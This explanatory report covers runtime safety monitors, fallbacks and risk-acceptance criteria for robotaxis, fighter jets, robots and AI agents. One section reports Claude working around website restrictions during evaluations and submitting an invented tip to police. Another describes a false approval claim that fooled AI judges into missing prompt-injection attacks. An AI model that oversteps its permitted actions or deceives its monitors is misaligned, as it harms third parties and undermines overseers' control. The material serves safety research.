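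Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies. But a count of saves omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't confirm the 98 percent estimate.

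The system's known gaps are mostly deliberate. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or if equipment it relies on has failed. Pilots can also turn it off or choose smaller margins for low flying. AFRL notes that the system depends on GPS and the terrain database, so an error in either could put the predicted path in the wrong place. Verger reported in *Popular Science* that more than 300 older F-16s still lacked the system and that the Air Force expected to begin fitting it to them in early 2022.

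Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy task, because the ground does not move, its location is mapped, and climbing is nearly always the safer response when an aircraft is about to hit it. No single manoeuvre is as reliably safe for a vehicle on a city street.

### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator.

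*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that report and an engineering firm's analysis. The car struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. It started moving again after another 0.05 seconds and reached 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. It made its final stop only because the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

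According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled over or stayed put after a collision, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It pulled over this time because it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been reasonable. The engineering firm found no hardware or software failure.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. He also thinks it should wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred to get its cars out of traffic quickly because of earlier criticism of robotaxis that blocked streets. Cruise changed the software and said that the new version would have kept the car where it was.

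Before the change, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's fleet has driven over 100 million miles. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have one to ten such collisions over that distance.

### The blackout in San Francisco

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when some of them blocked the road while waiting for an answer from remote staff. A fire at a substation had cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes to ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

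Waymo robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to Waymo data that city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation.

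Asking for help is a sensible precaution for a single car. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), Waymo's lawyer says that the company deliberately biased its cars towards asking during early deployment, and that this worked in smaller outages. But asking fails when many cars need help at once for the same reason. Suppose 20 operators can each answer two requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 30 minutes. Fjørtoft and Rødseth treat the operators' response time as a known maximum when they plan for ships, but here it depends on how many other vehicles are in trouble.

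Waymo would not tell the city how many vehicles it has per remote operator, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would shorten the queue, but some of the stopped cars were blocking each other. Stanford CIS notes that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

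Waymo's own remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would rely less on confirmation. Other conditions can still stop many cars at once. In November 2026, the company paused its service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Where stopping is safe

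Most fallbacks for road vehicles aim for a minimal risk condition. Koopman warns that the name is misleading because J3016 requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash, not minimize it.

The mathematics of safe sets can hide the same problem. A stopped vehicle stays stopped, so a model that contains only the vehicle's motion treats every stopped position as safe. It gives the same result for a car park, a junction in front of a fire engine and the railway crossing in Miami where a train destroyed a Coco delivery robot. The model can distinguish these positions only if the designer includes the train, the fire engine or the person under the car among the hazards.

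A fallback that looks for a better place to stop has to detect people, predict traffic and steer, so it is no longer the simple, verifiable backup that justified the architecture. Cruise's pullover was a fallback of this kind. Stopping at once needs much less perception but leaves the car wherever it happens to be. A developer can ease this trade-off by keeping the car out of places where it could not stop safely, for example by not letting it enter a junction or railway crossing until there is room on the far side.

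### Late and needless interventions

A monitor can miss a danger or react too late, or it can intervene when nothing is wrong. A larger margin makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift door. The door must not miss a person in the way, but it can often reopen needlessly because people can nearly always take the stairs. Fighter pilots are far less tolerant of false alarms.

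Needless interventions can outnumber useful ones because danger is rare. Suppose a monitor assesses a million situations, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches 99 percent of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the harmless situations, it will intervene about 1,010 times, about 1,000 of them needlessly.

On the road, a needless intervention can itself cause harm. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles that might brake unexpectedly. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says that such braking may cause a closely following vehicle to hit the car from behind.

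Calculating the recoverable states more accurately can reduce both errors. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules worked out in advance need little computation during operation but become too conservative when the safe region is too small. Calculating the region during operation can recover some of the lost space, but it adds software that engineers have to verify.

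### Letting the main controller overrule the checker

An easier way to avoid needless interventions is to let the main controller overrule the checker. For example, a checker that keeps a wide clearance from obstacles to simplify its calculation may stop a vehicle from entering an alley only slightly wider than the vehicle. The main controller has a more detailed model of the surroundings and may correctly determine that the vehicle fits.

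Koopman objects that this defeats the purpose of the architecture. A faulty main controller can also wrongly calculate that the vehicle fits, and the checker can no longer stop it. Developers would have to verify the main controller as rigorously as the checker, which is what they were trying to avoid.

Koopman disputes some developers' claim that the main controller will either detect its own faults or fall silent. A checker that watches for a regular "heartbeat" signal may miss a failure, because a timer can keep sending the signal after much of the other software has crashed. Passing a self-test shows at best that the controller works as designed, and the design may be unsafe. He recommends asking whether a malicious main controller that knew every detail of the system could cause harm. If so, the controller is part of the safety system, however unlikely the failure seems.

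Bansal, Yu and colleagues propose a safety layer that can use the main software to help with a difficult manoeuvre when it has detected no critical fault in that software. This could avoid some unnecessary stops, but an undetected fault could then affect the response to an emergency.

Auto GCAS lets the main controller, the pilot, interrupt its manoeuvre. Koopman's argument still holds, because the Air Force trains pilots to fly safely and makes them responsible for the aircraft. Those reasons for allowing an override would not apply to an unverified neural network flying the aircraft. Human overrides also carry a risk. In Chicago, for example, a remote operator steered a Coco robot through a bus shelter.

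If the checker is too cautious, Koopman suggests improving it instead. A checker that used a more exact shape for the vehicle could allow it into the alley. This makes the checker more complex and gives developers more software to build to the highest standard, so they have to decide how much extra freedom is worth the work.

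## Limits on robots and software agents run by general-purpose AI models

A safety checker can tell whether a vehicle will fit through an alley by comparing the vehicle's width with the alley's. No such comparison exists for a household robot told to tidy the kitchen, or for a software assistant that reads someone's e-mail, pays bills and fills in web forms. Such robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. The assistant is a tool-using agent, a language model that acts through other software.

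### Why the earlier methods fit badly

Safety filters and backup controllers need a measured state, a known set of safe states and a command they can evaluate. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) points out that a vision-language-action model may produce waypoints, a plan or a piece of code instead of such a command, and that the format can change from one version to the next. A filter can still limit the speed of the robot's arm once other software has turned the plan into motor commands, but it can't determine whether the robot has picked up medicine or bleach.

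Designers can't list the hazards in advance either. Auto GCAS protects a fighter pilot only from flying into the ground, but a robot that accepts any sentence will receive requests its designers never considered. Even an innocent request can lead to a dangerous movement. "Move to the target pallet" passes any check for malicious instructions, but the robot may carry it out by driving through an aisle that only looks clear. The models' own refusals offer little protection. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which even the most cautious system refused only 10 percent of hazardous tasks.

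The boundary between safe and unsafe actions may also be impossible to measure. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, imagines an assistant that must not pay any recipient more than a set amount per day, send anything after the user withdraws access, or e-mail personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the first two rules exactly, by adding up payments and recording when the user withdraws access. It can't do this for the third, because whether an e-mail contains personal information depends on what the text means. Another AI model, called a judge, usually has to estimate that, and it will sometimes be wrong.

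### Authorising one action at a time

The common response is to apply Koopman's doer/checker arrangement to each action that the model proposes. Qin and colleagues describe a detailed version for robots:

1. The model proposes a skill, such as grasping, together with settings such as the object and the grip. Each skill has a written description of the conditions and permissions it needs, its level of risk and how to undo it.
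2. An admission check establishes whether the robot has permission to use this skill in its present environment.
3. A policy check compares the specific request with the rules for that environment, such as force limits and forbidden zones. It allows the action, modifies it, escalates it to a person or blocks it.
4. A monitor watches the action while it runs and can pause it, stop it, reverse it or hand over to a person.
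5. A log records the proposal, the decisions and the outcome.

Suppose a robot has to fetch an object from a room where people work. The software lets it drive there as proposed but reduces the speed and force of its grasp. When someone walks in, the monitor pauses the arm and alerts a supervisor, and the robot resumes once the area is clear.

The check may use the same physics as earlier envelopes. In Or's example, the proposed command is for a warehouse robot to drive at 1.2 m/s. The robot takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must keep a margin of 0.2 m, so its stopping distance is 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 m. If something blocks its view and only 0.8 m of floor is confirmed clear, the software must not allow the command unchanged, but it could lower the speed to 1 m/s, which requires 0.76 m.

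If an outdated map shows 3 m of clear floor, the same calculation allows 1.2 m/s and the robot may hit a pallet. The review calls this a silent failure, meaning that the system authorises an action that the true situation does not permit, or for which the evidence is too weak, while everything appears to work normally. Assuming the worst values within the range of error, as in RSS, helps only if the designer knows how wrong the map and sensor readings can be.

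### Gaps in the research on physical systems

The review covers eleven bodies of research, including robot models and their training data, simulators, self-driving, safety filters, runtime assurance, methods for estimating uncertainty, and attacks on robots that use language models. It concludes that none of them provides a complete check between an opaque model and the hardware. Safety filters assume the estimated state is correct. Filters for harmful language ignore geometry and timing, and a detector of unfamiliar data raises a warning but does not determine what the robot should do next.

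Published studies also seldom measure whether authorisation works. They report how often robots complete tasks, which can improve while the robots still take forbidden actions. One proposal is to measure the share of invalid actions that the software stops, the share of valid actions that it also stops, whether it acts in time, and how severe the remaining violations are.

These measures would be useful, but the evidence for the gap is weaker than it looks. In the review, Or, the chief executive of a company called STATE16, selected sources for their relevance to authorisation and relied on personal interpretation to rate what each field covers. Fields with other aims were bound to cover authorisation only in part. The review also did not test any systems.

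### What a gate can enforce

Ray studies the limits of such checks for software agents mathematically. A gate decides on each action before it happens and cannot undo it. Ray's first theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. Under that assumption, the gate can enforce a rule without disturbing agents that obey the rule if and only if every violation occurs at a definite step and the gate has enough memory to recognise that step.

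A daily spending cap meets this condition, but a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation does not, because the confirmation might still come later. If the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back if no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed.

A second theorem drops the assumption of correct answers. It states that, for a single decision, there is a best possible trade-off between missing violations and blocking harmless actions, which no combination of judges can improve on without more information. The theorem assumes that the gate does not influence what the agent proposes.

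In practice, a gate that blocks forbidden actions often changes how an agent behaves. Two agents may behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge, yet after a block one stops and the other tries another forbidden action. Ray proves that recordings of ungated behaviour therefore cannot, in general, show how well a gate will work. Developers have to test the agent with the gate in place, or have a full model of how it reacts to the gate.

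A developer may want a program that checks whether a set of rules can ever block anything. No program can do this for every set of rules that uses two counters that can go down as well as up, but the check is possible for a class of rules whose counters only go up. This class covers spending caps, quotas and withdrawn access.

### Small errors over a long task

If q is the share of proposed actions that break a rule, β the share of those that the gate misses, and H the number of actions in a task, the probability of at least one violation is

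R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

If 2 percent of an agent's proposed actions break a rule and the gate misses 5 percent of those, one proposed action in 1,000 is a violation that gets through. The probability of at least one such violation is 9.5 percent over a task of 100 actions and 63 percent over 1,000. These probabilities hold if the steps are independent and the agent doesn't react to the gate.

Ray also gives a guarantee that does not assume independence. To keep the probability of an unsafe task below δ, the developer uses known violations to set the gate so that it misses at most a fraction δ/H of them. If δ is 1 percent and H is 100 actions, the gate can miss at most one violation in 10,000. The standard calculation then needs at least 9,999 example violations, and with fewer it can certify only a gate that blocks everything. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing by H and lowers the minimum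 to 99 tasks. In both cases, the examples must resemble what the agent will encounter in use.

Ray gave 23 judges 132 short instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 35 of which were attacks. When the permitted miss rate was 5 percent, every judge had to block every instruction. This reflects the amount of data more than the quality of the judges, because the calculation needs at least 19 attacks and each half of the data contained only 17 or 18. When the permitted rate was 10 percent, one mid-sized judge missed 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions.

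An attacker can also make real cases differ from the examples. When Ray added a short false claim of approval to the text shown to the judges, the share of attacks missed rose clearly for 8 of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

In a further test, an agent worked through 949 tasks without a gate and then with each of two gates.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
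| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Actions blocked | none | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate reduced successful attacks by more than 90 percent, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's improvement could be due to chance. When Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without it, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Some of those 22 succeeded because a block had changed the agent's later behaviour, which recordings would not have revealed.

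### Results for simulated robots

Qin and colleagues tested their authorisation layer in 1,000 trials with a simulated robot arm on a mobile base. In half the trials, the robot attempted an action it wasn't permitted to take. In the others, a permitted action went wrong, for example because the arm used too much force or a person came too close. The table compares the layer with the researchers' own version of RoboGuard, an earlier system that checks plans only before the robot carries them out.

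| | Checks before execution only | Full layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions stopped | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during execution | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failures | 38.3% | 90.7% |

The layer never blocked a permitted action. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation, and they expect false rejections in real use. False rejections were much more common with Ray's judges, which had to interpret ordinary text. No request bypassed the layer's checks, but the checks wrongly allowed 17 of 507 unauthorised actions.

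The experiment shows that stopping and recovering help once the monitor has detected a problem. But the 61.3 percent figure is weak evidence of how well a real monitor would detect violations, because the researchers gave the monitor a fixed chance of detection in each of four environments, and those chances average 60 percent.

The monitor detected people who came too close only 24.8 percent of the time. It looked for people in just one of the four environments, the one that robots and people share, so this average doesn't show how well it worked there. Raising its sensitivity to the maximum in all four environments increased overall detection to 96.4 percent, but the published results for that test do not include false alarms, which become more common as sensitivity rises.

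This design also requires separate, named skills that it can check. Some vision-language-action models lack these because they turn images directly into continuous movement. For those models, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting speed or workspace instead. Such limits, described in earlier sections, do not distinguish medicine from bleach.

Permission to use a skill may not remain valid after the skill changes. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) updated a simulated robot's skills six times. When new versions simply replaced old ones, the robot completed 72.9 percent of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations had reached 60 percent by the last round. When each version first had to pass compatibility checks and trial runs, the robot completed 67.4 percent of its tasks with no unsafe activations. Running a new version alongside the old one, without giving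 the new one control, revealed 40 percent of the faults that isolated tests had missed.

### Anthropic's restriction on internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of this behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish its task. The company considered the real-world impact minimal.

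In one case, Claude submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, a hazard nobody had listed. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it went no further. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, a delay the department called unacceptable.

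Anthropic already had a form of action authorisation. An earlier update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Sending a false tip through an ordinary web form falls into neither category.

In response to the new cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also began to remove or fix training environments that reward models for working around restrictions, and said that alignment training alone may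 not be enough.

The suspension limits where the system may operate, like Boston's ban on delivery robots in a snow emergency. A network can enforce it by blocking the model's access to a site, without anyone having to judge whether a particular form is harmless. The limit also has low permissiveness, because it rules out harmless uses of the web. When Anthropic tested new detection tools, they blocked all the reported cases. Passing that test is necessary, but it covered only cases that were already known, and the police tip caused trouble because it was not known beforehand.

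### "Acceptable Misalignment"

Limits are even harder to set for robots that continue to learn after people start using them. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that no one can fully align such robots with human values. People disagree about who should choose the values and which ones to include, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions. The paper therefore sets out three conditions that the remaining risk of misaligned behaviour must meet to be acceptable.

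The risk must be limited, and judging whether it is means considering the probability and severity of harm, how many people the robot exposes, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small harms add up. The risk must also be justified to the public, with attention to who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. The assessment must remain open to revision as new evidence appears.

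Robots would reach private homes in four stages. Developers first make a robot reliable and ensure that its appearance does not suggest abilities it lacks. Experts then decide where it may work, and if a setting is too risky, they reject or adapt it. In the third stage, the robot learns in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where staff can supervise it and phase out unwanted behaviour. The result is an "authorized envelope" of behaviour that the robot may learn. People can use the robot at home only in the fourth stage, once this envelope is in place.

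The false police tip is a useful test of van Lier and colleagues' criterion, although they wrote it for robots and leave open how it would apply to systems that use language models. The harm was small, but this was due to the police department's spam filter. The risk fell on a city that had not agreed to it. Anthropic revised its limits, but it did not notice the problem for 72 days. On these facts, the earlier arrangement clearly fails the second condition and does poorly on the other two. It would probably have passed a criterion based only on the size of the harm.

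The criterion helps much less in deciding how much risk to accept. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out playgrounds, which they give as an example of acceptable risk, because a child can die in a fall. They presumably mean that a low probability is not enough by itself, but then a developer still needs to know what else is required. If one care robot bruises someone every week and another breaks someone's hip every ten years, the three conditions identify relevant differences between the robots but don't determine which one is acceptable.

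People who can't agree on who should choose a robot's values may also disagree on who should judge whether its risks are justified. The framework does not specify who would oversee the stages.

Enforcing the authorized envelope would be difficult too. Ray's first theorem is about software agents, but its reasoning also applies to a check that must stop a robot's irreversible actions in advance. Such a check could enforce "never enter the bathroom while someone is inside" if the robot reliably detects people. Van Lier and colleagues also want to exclude behaviour that helps the user but inconveniences others, but there may be no definite step at which a robot starts to do that.

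## Rules for deciding how much risk is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues' conditions for home robots do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Railways, aviation and some other industries have rules that compare a system's risk with a number. Developers of automated vehicles have borrowed several of these rules, partly through ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that a vehicle's limitations cause even when nothing has broken. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 permits qualitative criteria but mainly promotes four quantitative ones: ALARP, GAMAB, minimum endogenous mortality and positive risk balance.

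Each rule needs different data, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). For ALARP, the developer assesses whether further safety measures are feasible. GAMAB can use the criteria of comparable systems already in service. Minimum endogenous mortality uses statistics from the target market, and positive risk balance needs an estimate of how much the new system reduces risk.

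The rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same fleet. Suppose that 4,000 robotaxis in an American city of a million people drive 200 million miles a year at an average of 20 mph. The developer correctly expects 1.6 deaths a year, or 0.8 per 100 million miles, and a quarter of the victims will be riders. Human drivers on the same roads cause 1.0 death per 100 million miles.

### Rules from other industries

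The rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) comes from British law. In 1949, after the collapse of an underground roadway killed a miner, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In numbers, the operator must adopt a measure if

C ≤ g · V · D,

where C is its yearly cost, D is the number of deaths it prevents each year, V is the value placed on preventing one death, and g is a factor above 1 that represents "grossly". If an extra sensor costs $2,000 per car per year and prevents 0.4 deaths, C is $8 million. With V at $10 million and g at 3, the right-hand side is $12 million, so the fleet is unacceptable until it has the sensor. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with g at 1, would let the operator leave it out.

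Being safer than human drivers does not help a fleet pass this test. But a much more dangerous fleet could also pass if every further improvement cost too much, so British regulators combine ALARP with an upper limit on individual risk. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that two standards for automated vehicles, UL 4600 and PAS 1881, refer to ALARP.

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", and comes from French railways. The total risk of a new system must not exceed that of an equivalent existing one. A closely related version, GAME, replaces "good" with "equivalent". The robotaxi fleet passes if it is compared with human driving on the same roads, but it fails if the regulator compares it with a rival robotaxi fleet already operating at 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. The standard therefore becomes stricter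 as technology improves. Because the rule applies to total risk, a new system can be worse in one respect if it makes up for this elsewhere.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a German rule, starts from the death rate of children aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die. The European railway standard EN 50126 gives this rate as 2 in 10,000 per year. A new system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, on the assumption that about 20 technical systems endanger each person. The limit is therefore 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

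The fleet's 1.6 deaths among a million residents give each resident an average risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, well within the limit. But at 0.2 rider deaths per 100 million miles, a commuter who rides 10,000 miles a year has a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the limit. If the fleet grew tenfold without any change in the cars, the average resident's risk would exceed the limit too. Junietz, Steininger and Winner compared the risks that people accept in other fields and likewise concluded that the acceptable risk depends on the group concerned and on the share of vehicles that are automated.

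Aviation uses fixed targets. The best known limits each kind of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to at most once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators derived this from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure.

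Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adopted the same number, 10⁻⁹ per hour, for self-driving cars, but applied it to all deaths together. They chose it to reduce the human rate, by their estimate 10⁻⁶ per hour, by a factor of 1,000. The robotaxi fleet drives 10 million hours a year and has a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 160 times the target. If 10⁻⁹ applied separately to each of 100 kinds of fatal failure, as in aviation, the total allowed would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the fleet would exceed it by only 60 percent. A target per hour means little until someone specifies which events it covers.

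Converting between these rules is also awkward. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria may refer to deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a general balance of risk, and that developers must still decide how to weigh different kinds of risk against each other.

### Positive risk balance and the choice of human driver

Positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) traces this rule to the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which wrote in 2017 that licensing such systems cannot be justified unless they promise at least some reduction in harm. The German car industry has used the rule as its main guide since then.

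The test is whether R(automated) < R(human), but R(human) depends on which people drive which cars on which roads. The table compares the fleet's 0.8 deaths with several possible baselines.

| Human drivers in the comparison | Deaths per 100 million miles | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 1.35 | 41% lower |
| Same roads and weather | 1.0 | 20% lower |
| Same roads, sober and attentive | 0.67 | 20% higher |
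| Same roads, sober and attentive, in new cars | 0.5 | 60% higher |
| British average | 0.52 | 54% higher |

The two national averages follow from figures that Koopman and Widen cite, one death per 74 million miles in the US and one per 192 million in the UK. The other rows are invented, but the differences are plausible. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A fleet that keeps to safer roads can therefore have a lower death rate than the state average while driving less safely than the people on those roads.

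The third row assumes that impaired or distracted drivers cause 40 percent of the deaths and drive 10 percent of the miles. The remaining drivers cause 60 percent of the deaths over 90 percent of the miles, so their rate is 1.0 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Removing the deaths but not the miles would incorrectly give 0.6.

The fourth row matters because robotaxis are new cars with modern safety equipment. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that causes 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers only because all its cars have automatic emergency braking. Each car is more dangerous with automated driving on than when a person drives it, but the emergency braking more than offsets the added danger. They call this a risk subsidy. As some real-world evidence, they cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one driving automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it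 on than off.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. Whether robotaxis will make a city's streets safer depends on the drivers and cars they replace, but the fair way to judge how well the software drives is to compare it with a sober person in the same car.

The choice of which crashes to count can also change the result. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) excludes collisions that other road users cause and the automated system cannot prevent. Unless the crash figure for human drivers excludes the same kinds of collision, the automated system will look safer than it is.

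### Absence of unreasonable risk

The car standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical limit on risk, and developers and regulators apply it in several ways.

Koopman and Widen explain that carmakers tend to assess each hazard separately and consider a vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. If a robotaxi fleet had 200 unrelated hazards, each causing 0.004 deaths per 100 million miles, every one might look negligible, but together they would cause 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. UL 4600 bases acceptability on the overall risk instead.

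The US regulator NHTSA looks for a specific defect or behaviour that it can link to a pattern of incidents. It could demand a recall if robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, even if they caused fewer deaths than human drivers. A high crash rate without a recognisable pattern is less likely to lead to a recall. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. There might be no defect to justify a recall, even though the streets might become more dangerous than they are now, since most of today's drivers are older and safer.

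The UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's regulation on automated vehicles both define an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). If the sober and attentive drivers in the table represent that standard, the robotaxi fleet does not meet it.

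### The careful and competent driver

In a joint report in 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards for automated vehicles:

- Option A: as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- Option B: as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault.
- Option C: safer overall than the average human driver.

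The average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified, while competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents. Of 89 responses, 24 favoured option C, 22 option A and only 5 option B. The other 38 suggested changes or alternatives, such as a 75 percent reduction in casualties or a standard that rises by 5 percent every other year. Nobody argued that the economic or social benefits of automated driving would justify more injuries.

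The robotaxi fleet passes option C when compared with the average American driver but fails it when compared with the average British driver, which is the comparison the Law Commissions wanted. Option B is harder to apply than it looks because, read literally, it would rule out any crash that was the fleet's fault, however many miles the fleet drove.

The main argument for option A concerns how people respond to bad driving. Society prosecutes drunk drivers who kill people rather than simply accepting the deaths. The Law Commissions observe that a standard based on the average would treat an occasional crash of that kind by an automated car as acceptable.

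The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of these principles, which sets the standard at the same level of safety as these drivers. British law already uses the phrase "careful and competent" to judge human drivers, but respondents to an earlier call for evidence did not define it clearly. The draft therefore describes behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws, interacting safely with other people and adapting to the weather. Developers who compare their vehicles with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

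The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane keeping. Such a driver would be someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target because British deployments will be too small to show a statistically significant result for some time. It also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent", partly because nobody had defined one and partly because it expected this to delay deployment.

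A behavioural standard is useful because an examiner can apply it before the cars have driven many miles. But the department also assumes that vehicles which behave carefully and competently will collectively be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety for machines than for people. Someone who handles a junction well in a driving test can almost certainly also recognise a person lying in the road, whereas learned software may handle the junction perfectly and fail to recognise the person.

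### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to determine whether an automated vehicle is ready for deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, proposes the twelve criteria that the company uses to review each new release. An SAE journal published the paper in 2026.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
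|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have found the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable check |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with people |
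| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
| Rules of the road | How often it breaks traffic laws |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How it performs where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
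| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet and can suspend it |

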